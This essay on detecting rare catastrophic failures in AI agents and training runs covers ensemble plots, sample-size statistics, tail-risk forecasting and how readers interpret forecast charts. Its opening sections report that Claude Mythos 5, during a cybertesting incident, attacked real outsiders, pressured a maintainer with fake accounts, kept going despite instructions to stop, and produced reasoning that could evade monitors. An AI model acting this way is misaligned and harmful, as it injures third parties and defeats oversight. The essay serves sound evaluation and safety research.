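In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some agents had targeted real people and organisations during a test of their hacking skills. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. According to its *Incident Report*, agents did this in 10 of 122 rollouts of the same challenge (8%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine cases in 43 rollouts (21%) for its own model, Claude Mythos 5. The other models had one case in 79 rollouts (about 1%), so the overall rate of 8% describes neither group well.

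In the worst rollout, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident many times without internet access to find out whether it was a one-off.

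They started each replay from a summary of the original rollout, taken just before the agent submitted the code. Agents on long tasks routinely work from such summaries because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Much like a forecast ensemble, the method used nine versions, with zero to 16 clarifications, and 25 replays of each, for 225 replays per model.

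Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, with enough clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

Across ten models, 42% of the replays continued the attack or prepared for it, but none of Claude Opus 5.5's did. Every replay started with an attack already under way, so these rates don't estimate how often one would begin in a fresh rollout. Mythos 5's original nine out of 43 is a better guide to that, though it covers all kinds of unauthorised action, not just this one.

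Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran each one up to five times per model. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver harmful code to someone outside the test. It also shows the main reason found in the model's reasoning when it did not carry out an attack.

| Model | Rollouts | Reached the final stage | Main reason for not attacking |
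|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
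| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might behave worse if an attack were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because 153 of its 200 rollouts ran out of room for text before the test ended. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% comes from a single rollout, which the researchers would have had a two-in-three chance of missing if they had run each scenario once instead of three times.

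The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model in the table, while Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of rollouts. Newer Claude models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for a related reason, since it stated in its reasoning that the simulator's responses were fabricated in 89% of its rollouts.

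### Giving a transcript a vertical axis

A spaghetti plot needs a number for its vertical axis. A weather forecast gives a pressure at every hour, and a simulated robot collects a reward at every step. A language agent produces text and actions, which have no natural numerical scale, so plotting its runs requires choosing something to measure, such as money in Vending-Bench.

Using step number as the horizontal axis is also a problem. The agent may read a file in one step in one rollout and take ten steps in another, so step 200 need not correspond to the same point in both. Aligning rollouts by events, such as the first contact with an outsider, often makes more sense.

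An AI judge can provide the vertical axis by labeling each step of a rollout. Järviniemi and colleagues divided the conduct in their scenarios into five stages, from investigating an outsider to attempting delivery. They published the percentage of rollouts that reached each stage, but the same labels could also be used to plot a line for each rollout, showing whether the agent escalated slowly or all at once.

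As with scores, averaging these lines would hide the worst case. If one rollout reaches stage 5 and four stay at stage 1, the mean is only 1.8. The stages also don't always occur in the same order. Some agents attempted delivery without first trying to influence a human reviewer.

Another option is to plot a running count of harmful actions. Rabanser and colleagues report the average number of violations per test run, broken down by severity, and find that wrong charges and refunds are the most common. The breakdown is needed because a single total would show Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily threats to its supplier as a steeply rising line, but an agent's deletion of a company's only database as a count of one.

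A plot can also show how far each rollout has departed from the others, for example using the edit distance between action sequences. In the refund example, rollout 5 separates from the rest at step 2. No one has to decide in advance what counts as harmful, so this method could find problems that nobody expected. But agents often vary the order of their actions, so most departures will be harmless. The method also fails when bad behaviour is normal. In the replays where Mythos 5 attacked 25 times out of 25, no rollout would have stood out for attacking.

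Whichever axis they choose, engineers should link each line to its transcript. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### When the judge is wrong

Small error rates matter a lot when the event is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 rollouts are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

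| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The judge's labels give a harm rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. On a spaghetti plot, 100 of the 109 alarming lines would be false alarms.

There is a standard correction. If m is the measured rate, s the share of harmful rollouts that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

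true rate = (m − f) / (s − f).

Here that gives (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.1%, which is correct. But the correction works only if the engineer knows f very precisely. If the estimate of f is 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.2%, and at 1.1% it becomes negative. To estimate f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 9,900 harmless transcripts by hand, nearly as many as the whole set contains. Reading the 109 flagged transcripts is far easier and removes all the false alarms.

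This doesn't recover the harmful rollout that the judge missed. If the engineer also reads 200 of the unflagged transcripts at random, there is only a 2% chance that they include it.

A judge may also be more likely to miss the cases that matter. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5's reasoning often included poorly supported arguments that its target was part of the simulation, and a judge that reads them may accept them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. Running the same judge again would not help much if it makes the same mistake each time. Their study used Claude Opus 5 to label all the results, including Opus 5's. For a model like Mythos 5.1, with one attack in 300 rollouts, a single wrong label could double the measured rate or reduce it to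 zero.

Developers have so many transcripts that they have little choice but to use AI judges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those 9.2 million, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms.

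An earlier search had found three incidents, but it covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed its models could have had internet access. The fourth incident, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer.

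## How many runs must be drawn before a rare catastrophe appears?

A spaghetti plot can show a catastrophe only if one happened in at least one of the runs. Suppose each run has the same probability p of ending in catastrophe, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. One run avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, so all n runs avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one catastrophe is therefore

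1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Catastrophes per run | 5 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

Researchers often train five agents per setting. If one training run in 100 goes badly wrong, five runs will include a bad one only 4.9% of the time. Fifty rollouts are no better at revealing something an agent does once in 1,000 attempts. Even the 100 runs per task in Tanaka and Mahmood's study would miss a 1-in-100 failure more than a third of the time. Meteorologists have the same problem, which is one reason some run ensembles with thousands of members.

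The runs also have to vary in whatever causes the catastrophe. If neither the agent nor its simulator is random, a thousand rollouts from the same starting position will be identical.

### When none of the runs fails

Suppose an engineer makes n runs and none of them fails. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the same formula limits how high it could plausibly be. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so

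p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an agent completes 3,000 rollouts without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but it could easily be 1 in 2,000, because an agent with that rate has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 rollouts without failing. At that rate, an agent given a million tasks a day would fail about 500 times a day.

The approximation is too high when n is very small. For three clean runs, it gives 100%, while the exact bound is 63%. Three clean training runs therefore rule out only procedures that fail most of the time.

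The rule also helps with the simulated attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues studied. None of Claude Opus 5.5's 300 rollouts reached the final stage, so the upper bound is 1%. One of Claude Mythos 5.1's 300 rollouts did, and the equivalent bound for one failure is about 4.7/n, or 1.6%. These results can't establish which model is safer. The true bounds are probably looser, because each model's 300 rollouts were three attempts at the same 100 scenarios.

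### More seeds or more rollouts?

Suppose one seed in 20 produces an agent that fails in 10% of its rollouts, and agents from the other seeds never fail. An engineer who can run only 1,000 rollouts has to decide how to divide them among seeds.

| Seeds | Rollouts of each | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 5 | 200 | 23% |
| 20 | 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 10 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99% |

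The average failure rate across seeds is 0.5%. With p = 0.005 and n = 1,000, the formula gives a 99% chance of seeing a failure, however the engineer divides the rollouts among seeds. But rollouts of one agent all share its seed, so they are not independent tests of the training procedure. If the engineer tests only one seed, about 100 rollouts will fail if it is the bad one, and none will fail otherwise.

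With 20 seeds, making more than 50 rollouts of each hardly helps, because there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is bad, and extra rollouts can't reveal a bad agent that was never trained. It takes 59 seeds to have a 95% chance of including a bad one.

If instead every agent fails once in 1,000 rollouts, whatever its seed, then dividing the rollouts among more agents doesn't change the chance of seeing a failure, and the engineer might as well train only one.

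The analysis so far concerns the training procedure, but a developer who has already chosen a model to release needs to know how often that model fails, and can learn this only from its own rollouts. Suppose the developer tests 19 seeds, finds nothing wrong, and releases a twentieth without testing it. If one seed in 20 produces a bad model, the released model still has a 5% chance of being bad. Fifty clean rollouts of the released model would lower that chance to about 0.03%, because a bad model gets through 50 rollouts without failing only 0.5% of the time.

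The developer has to test the exact model users will get, because further training produces a different model and the count starts again from zero. Models trained from other seeds can still help the developer decide where to look for failures. Most of the prompts that broke one of Chang and colleagues' language models also broke models from other pretraining runs.

### Three seeds that happened to agree

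Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how unreliable results from a few seeds can be. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks in which an agent must collect reward while keeping a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, then calculated how the 95% confidence interval for the final score narrowed as they added seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

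On two tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and a robot pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, but "the next 17 contradicted" them. The three-seed interval alone could not have shown that later runs would differ.

Tomilin and colleagues found that seeds beyond the fifth added little precision on most tasks, and they used ten for their main results. That is reasonable for estimating a mean, but additional seeds are still useful for catching rare failures. If a failure affects one seed in 20, the chance of seeing it at least once is 23% with five seeds, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

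Their simulator is fast enough to make many runs practical. A run of 500 million steps on the reaching task takes 13 minutes with PPO on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 2,995 runs needed to be fairly sure of seeing a 1-in-1,000 training failure would take 27 days. Developers of large language models cannot repeat training thousands of times, so researchers have looked for ways to learn about failures too rare to appear in a small number of runs.

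### Forecasting the worst query from near misses

A language model may give a harmful answer to one query once in 100 responses and to another query once in a billion. A single response to each would probably look harmless in both cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method that uses this difference in probability to forecast failures that a test set does not contain.

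They begin by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the response will be harmful. Sampling thousands of responses per query is expensive, so in most of their experiments they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many kinds of data the logarithm of this share follows a straight line among the highest scores:

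ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that one query in n should exceed. Setting S = 1/n gives

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose one test query in 90 has a chance p of at least 0.1% of getting a harmful answer, and one in 900 has a chance of at least 1%. Then −ln p is 6.91 for the first and 4.61 for the second, so looking at ten times as many queries reduces it by a third. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third.

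| One query in | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 900 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 9,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 90,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

The worst query in a test set of 900 would have about a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, but a set of 90,000 is forecast to include one with about a 1 in 8 chance.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst probability. Across all their test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 1,000.

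The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72% of the time.

Small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If a model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

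1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the earlier formula with a different p for each query. For 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance, it comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The forecasts depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because one model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions. Real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and attackers adapt on purpose. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later work. They also checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a popular model answers billions of queries.

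### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They give two reasons why this can happen. The highest scores may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. They created the second problem in an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. By the detection formula, a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When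 the test set contained none, the line described only ordinary prompts, so extending it could not predict how the model would respond to the attacks.

This probably explains much of the difference from Jones and colleagues' results. Queries that one model writes from one set of instructions are likely to resemble each other more than real prompts do. A developer can therefore use the method to estimate how much worse a familiar kind of failure will get at scale, but should not rely on it to reveal an unfamiliar kind.

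Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. To check for this, they sampled longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies and the trained model in none. If the replies were independent, the rule of three would put the trained model's leak rate on those prompts below about 0.04%.

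### Looking for failures on purpose

Engineers can also choose starting positions that are likely to cause failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this for a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 rollouts. By the detection formula, it takes about 330,000 random rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than were used to train the agent.

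Earlier in training, the agent was weaker and fell much more often. Uesato and colleagues used records from that period to train a second network that predicts the chance of failure from each starting position. To look for a failure, they drew many random starting positions and ran the predictor on all of them, which takes very little compute. They then ran the agent only from the position with the highest predicted risk.

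| Median number of rollouts before the first failure | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starting positions chosen by the predictor | 5 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid, whose expected search time fell from three days to six minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

A failure found this way proves that the agent can fail, but not how often it would fail in normal use. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives less weight to situations that the tester has made artificially common. If P(x) is the normal probability of starting position x and Q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

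(1/n) × the sum of P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ) over the rollouts that failed.

Suppose 1% of starting positions are awkward, and the agent fails from 1 in 100 of those and never from the others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 3,000 random rollouts, the engineer has only a 26% chance of seeing any failure. If half of the rollouts start from awkward positions instead, about 15 fail. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, so the estimate is 15 × 0.02/3,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

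With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 rollouts to be 95% sure of estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also compared 50 humanoid agents from different points in training. In a long random test, 36 never failed, so a spaghetti plot of failures would have shown 36 identical flat lines. With the guided test, they could tell these agents apart and pick one at least three times as reliable as the one they picked with random testing.

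The predictor helps only if the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If a new weakness appears late in training, the predictor may steer tests away from it, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. Running random tests alongside the guided ones is a sensible precaution and at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Making harmful answers more common

Importance sampling also works on a language model's responses to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, which used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests had at least one harmful response among the 10,000.

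False alarms by the AI judge could inflate the second figure, because even very rare ones add up over 10,000 responses. The estimated probability of failure for each request is more informative than a count of requests that failed at least once.

To estimate these probabilities with less sampling, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal signals. They sampled responses from the unsafe version, then weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses have only a 4.9% chance of including a harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most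 commercial models.

Small changes in wording could greatly raise the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective at eliciting harm. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Phi-4, another of the models, would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An engineer could run the original request thousands of times without seeing a harmful answer.

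They then used estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, so the test matched the "deployment" unusually well. Schwarzer and Niekum's results with real prompts are a better guide to how such forecasts would perform in practice.

### Events rarer than one in 100,000

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways of estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For three very small language models and eight kinds of random input, they estimated how often the model's top choice for the next word or symbol would be a particular rare one. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. To find the correct probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, which would be infeasible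 for a large model.

Some of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the rare output more likely. Others used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability from the model's internal signals without finding an example. Their main version splits each signal into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Suppose a failure requires two unusual signals at once, and each occurs in one input in 10,000. In 65,000 inputs, each would occur six or seven times, but probably never together. If they are independent, the probability of both is 1 in 100 million. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 1 in 10,000, so wrongly assuming independence could lead evaluators to miss a serious risk.

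Importance sampling was more accurate overall than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs that produce a rare output can fail completely. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives one particular output of a secure hash function, a program designed to scramble its input, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output. Their experiments looked at one-word outputs, while real catastrophes usually involve long answers or many actions.

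Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that nobody would have in practice. Importance sampling also often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero, which is dangerous if a developer takes it literally.

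One proposed method approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be the last of six stages, each reached one time in ten from the one before, since 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. The method starts with many examples of the model's internal signals and scores how close each is to producing the rare output. It replaces the lowest-scoring examples with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats this until enough examples produce the output. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that passed each stage. The altered copies have to stay realistic, so the estimate depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the model's normal signals.

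When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a developer checking for catastrophic risks may prefer an estimate that tends to be too high, even if it is less accurate on average.

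## Can a reader pick out the one bad line?

Even when a chart plots every run, readers may miss a catastrophic one among the others. Most research on how people read such charts uses weather and climate forecasts, and the participants are usually students or members of the public, not engineers.

### Lines or bands

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested how well people can see the distribution of a set of forecasts. They took temperature projections up to 2099 from 22 climate models and made three artificial sets with similar trends. One was evenly spread, one followed a bell curve, and one had two clusters. They recruited 480 Americans and analysed the answers of 440. Each person saw one of the four sets in one of four displays.

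| Display | Contents |
|---|---|
| 22 lines | Every forecast |
| 9 lines | Nine forecasts that cover the full range |
| Two bands | The median, a 95% interval and a 50% interval |
| One band | The median and a 95% interval |

Participants then chose the picture that best matched the distribution, or answered that none did. The plot with 22 lines worked best. Its largest advantage was 64 percentage points (95% interval 43 to 81), over the two-band display when the forecasts were evenly spread. Of 16 comparisons between the 22-line plot and the bands, 11 clearly favoured the lines and none favoured the bands. The nine-line plot clearly beat the bands in nine of 16 comparisons. People who saw bands often assumed a bell curve when the distribution had a different shape.

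The test may have favoured the lines. For one question, the answer choices were small line charts, so people who had seen lines could compare them directly with the choices. The advantage was smaller on a second question, which used dots for the single year 2099.

Participants also chose which of two points was a realistic upper limit, one at or above the highest forecast and the other slightly below it. In all 16 comparisons, people who saw lines were more likely to choose the higher point. This is unsurprising because a 95% interval can leave out the most extreme forecasts, but it suggests that readers treat the edge of the drawing as the limit of what can happen. If the band on a training chart leaves out the failed runs, many readers will probably assume that no run failed.

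Designers often fade or thin some lines to reduce clutter. Zou and colleagues tested this on the nine-line display, recruiting another 900 people and analysing 796. They emphasised lines with many close neighbours and faded or thinned the isolated ones. People still recognised the distribution about as well as before, but fading changed what they considered possible. In the set with two clusters, reducing the most isolated lines to 26% opacity made people 23 percentage points less likely to choose the higher limit (95% interval 4 to 43). Only 2% of participants said they could not see the two faintest lines, so most people had probably seen the extreme forecasts and discounted them. Fading the lines further, to 10%, had a smaller and less certain effect, so the evidence is not entirely consistent. Thinning the lines made little difference.

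In climate forecasting, fading an odd forecast can be a reasonable way to keep it on the chart without giving it too much weight. But an engineer looking for rare failures most needs to see the isolated line, and Tanaka and Mahmood's percentile display can fade it.

### Hurricane tracks and the cone

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty" for each storm. The cone widens along the forecast path because forecasters are less sure of the storm's later positions. The storm's centre should stay inside the cone about two thirds of the time.

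*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared the cone with a display of separate tracks. Students estimated how large or how strong a hurricane would be when it reached an oil rig. Afterwards, 70% of those who saw the cone said their display showed the storm getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. The cone contains no information about the storm's size. A widening band on a training chart could mislead people in a similar way. They might think each agent is becoming erratic when the agents are steady but drifting apart.

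The cone's edge also misleads people. In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* (Witt and Clegg, 2021), students decided which towns to evacuate. With the cone, their decisions changed abruptly just outside its edge, from evacuating to staying. With moving dots that followed separate paths, their decisions changed more gradually, and they evacuated towns farther out.

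Separate tracks cause a different mistake. Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students two oil rigs and asked which would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast, but a track crossed only one rig. They then repeated the test with 35 other students, who could also answer that the damage would be equal, though the table leaves out those answers.

| Share of answers choosing the closer rig | Track crosses the closer rig | Track crosses the farther rig |
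|---|---|---|
| First test | 99.7% | 64% |
| Repeat | 99.99% | 55% |

The tracks are only a sample of the paths the storm could take. Another sample would cross other places, so a rig isn't in more danger just because one of the tracks touches it.

In *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition*, Padilla (2018) tried to remove this effect by drawing more tracks. She asked 200 students to rate the likely damage to a single rig on a scale of 1 to 7.

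| Tracks on the map | Rating with a track on the rig | Rating without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.55 | 2.84 | 1.71 |
| 17 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 1.28 |
| 33 | 3.98 | 2.80 | 1.18 |
| 65 | 4.24 | 2.68 | 1.56 |

Adding tracks helped up to a point. But only 42% of students who saw 65 tracks realised that the map did not show every possible path, compared with 63% of those who saw nine. Students who misunderstood this were also more influenced by a track on the rig.

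Padilla then showed other students a video before they saw the nine-track maps. A short one explaining how forecasters produce the tracks reduced the difference from 1.71 to 0.96. A longer one, which also described the mistake and gave practice in avoiding it, reduced it to 0.66. After the longer video, 90% of students knew that a track on the rig does not make a hit more likely, but their damage ratings were still higher when a track was on it. *The powerful influence of marks* (2020), a journal article on the same effect, also found that instructions reduced but did not eliminate it.

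Animation may not help either. Witt and Clegg found that students made similar evacuation choices whether they saw 18 fixed tracks or 18 moving dots. But they did not record whether a track or dot crossed the town, so they could not measure this mistake.

### When overreacting to one line is useful

None of these studies tested whether a reader can find a single dangerous run among hundreds. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show engineers a set of charts, half of which contain one dangerous run, vary the number of lines per chart, and count how often the engineers find the run and how often they report one that isn't there.

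The closest evidence comes from another of Witt and Clegg's experiments, in which 17 students saw red dots on paths that would bring a severe storm and orange dots on paths that would bring a moderate one. They evacuated towns near red dots more often than towns near black dots, which gave no information about severity. Near red dots, the forecast's uncertainty made no clear difference to their decisions. Colour can evidently make people take a severe outcome seriously, but they may then pay less attention to how likely it is. At least five of the 18 dots were red, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a single red dot.

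Giving one track extra weight is a mistake when a reader wants to estimate how likely a storm is to hit a particular place. But an engineer looking for catastrophes mainly wants to know whether one happened and what caused it. If one of 200 robots hits a person, its line deserves far more than 1/200 of the engineer's attention, and weighting all the lines equally would amount to averaging them by eye.

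Every chart has a worst line, even when every run is healthy. Suppose 200 healthy agents have scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 20. The lowest score will typically be about 845, and an engineer who changes the training procedure because of it is reacting to noise.

People may also learn to ignore the chart after repeated false alarms. Witt and Clegg warn that if a display makes more people feel at risk from a storm, they could use up supplies and clog roads. They don't know how people would respond after several storms had missed them. Similarly, an engineer who has investigated twenty unusual runs and found nothing wrong may not bother with the next one.

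Whether overreacting is worthwhile depends largely on what the reader does next. A response that costs C and would prevent a loss of L saves money on average when the probability of a real problem is greater than C/L. If the loss is a $10 million failure after release, that threshold is C divided by $10 million.

| Response to the odd line | Cost | Worthwhile if the chance of a real problem is above |
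|---|---|---|
| Read the record of that run | $100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Throw away the model and train again | $1 million | 1 in 10 |

So it makes sense to design a chart that draws attention to one odd line, as long as people then read that run's record. They should decide whether to retrain based on what they find there.

A chart with no bad line can also mislead. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) describes journalists who map fighting in war zones and worried that readers would take the points for a complete record of the battles. An engineer who sees 200 clean runs could likewise conclude that the agent never fails. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and the caption should include that figure.

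### A run too rare for a density plot

A density plot is a smooth curve whose height shows how common each score is. Software usually draws it by replacing each run with a small bell curve and adding the curves together.

Failures are easy to see in a plot when they are common. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN 250 times on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the other 30% around 250, so the density plot has two obvious peaks.

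Their plots for Mountain Car, where each curve again summarises 250 runs, include a rare failure. The horizontal axis extends to about −200 because at least one run scored that badly, but the curves look flat there. Readers would know about the run only from the caption, where it is described as too rare to be visible.

This is almost inevitable, because a peak's height depends on how many runs it represents. If 249 runs have the same score and one has a very different score, the main peak is 249 times as high as the bump for the odd run. If the peak is 10 centimetres tall, the bump is 0.4 millimetres tall. With 20,000 runs, it would be 0.005 millimetres.

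One solution is to add a small mark below the curve for each run, or at least for each of the worst ones. Another is to colour each pixel by the logarithm of the number of lines crossing it, which keeps sparse outliers visible. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) uses this method for software that turns complex data into a flat map and can produce a different map each time. Nylund, Correll and Padilla run the software up to 1,000 times and draw lines to show how the points move between runs.

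For example, suppose a pixel's colour strength is proportional to log(1 + number of lines through it), and the busiest pixel has 1,000 lines. A pixel with one line then gets about 10% of the full colour strength. On a linear scale it would get 0.1%, too faint to see.

### Displays for 20, 200 and 20,000 runs

With 20 runs, an engineer can draw every line at full opacity. If the lines cross a lot, small multiples may be clearer. Like forecasters' stamp maps, they give each run its own small chart.

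With 200 runs, the lines overlap too much to follow individually. The usual remedy is to make every line partly transparent, but this hides isolated runs. At 10% opacity, a place where 50 lines overlap has a combined opacity of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, while a run on its own stays at 10%.

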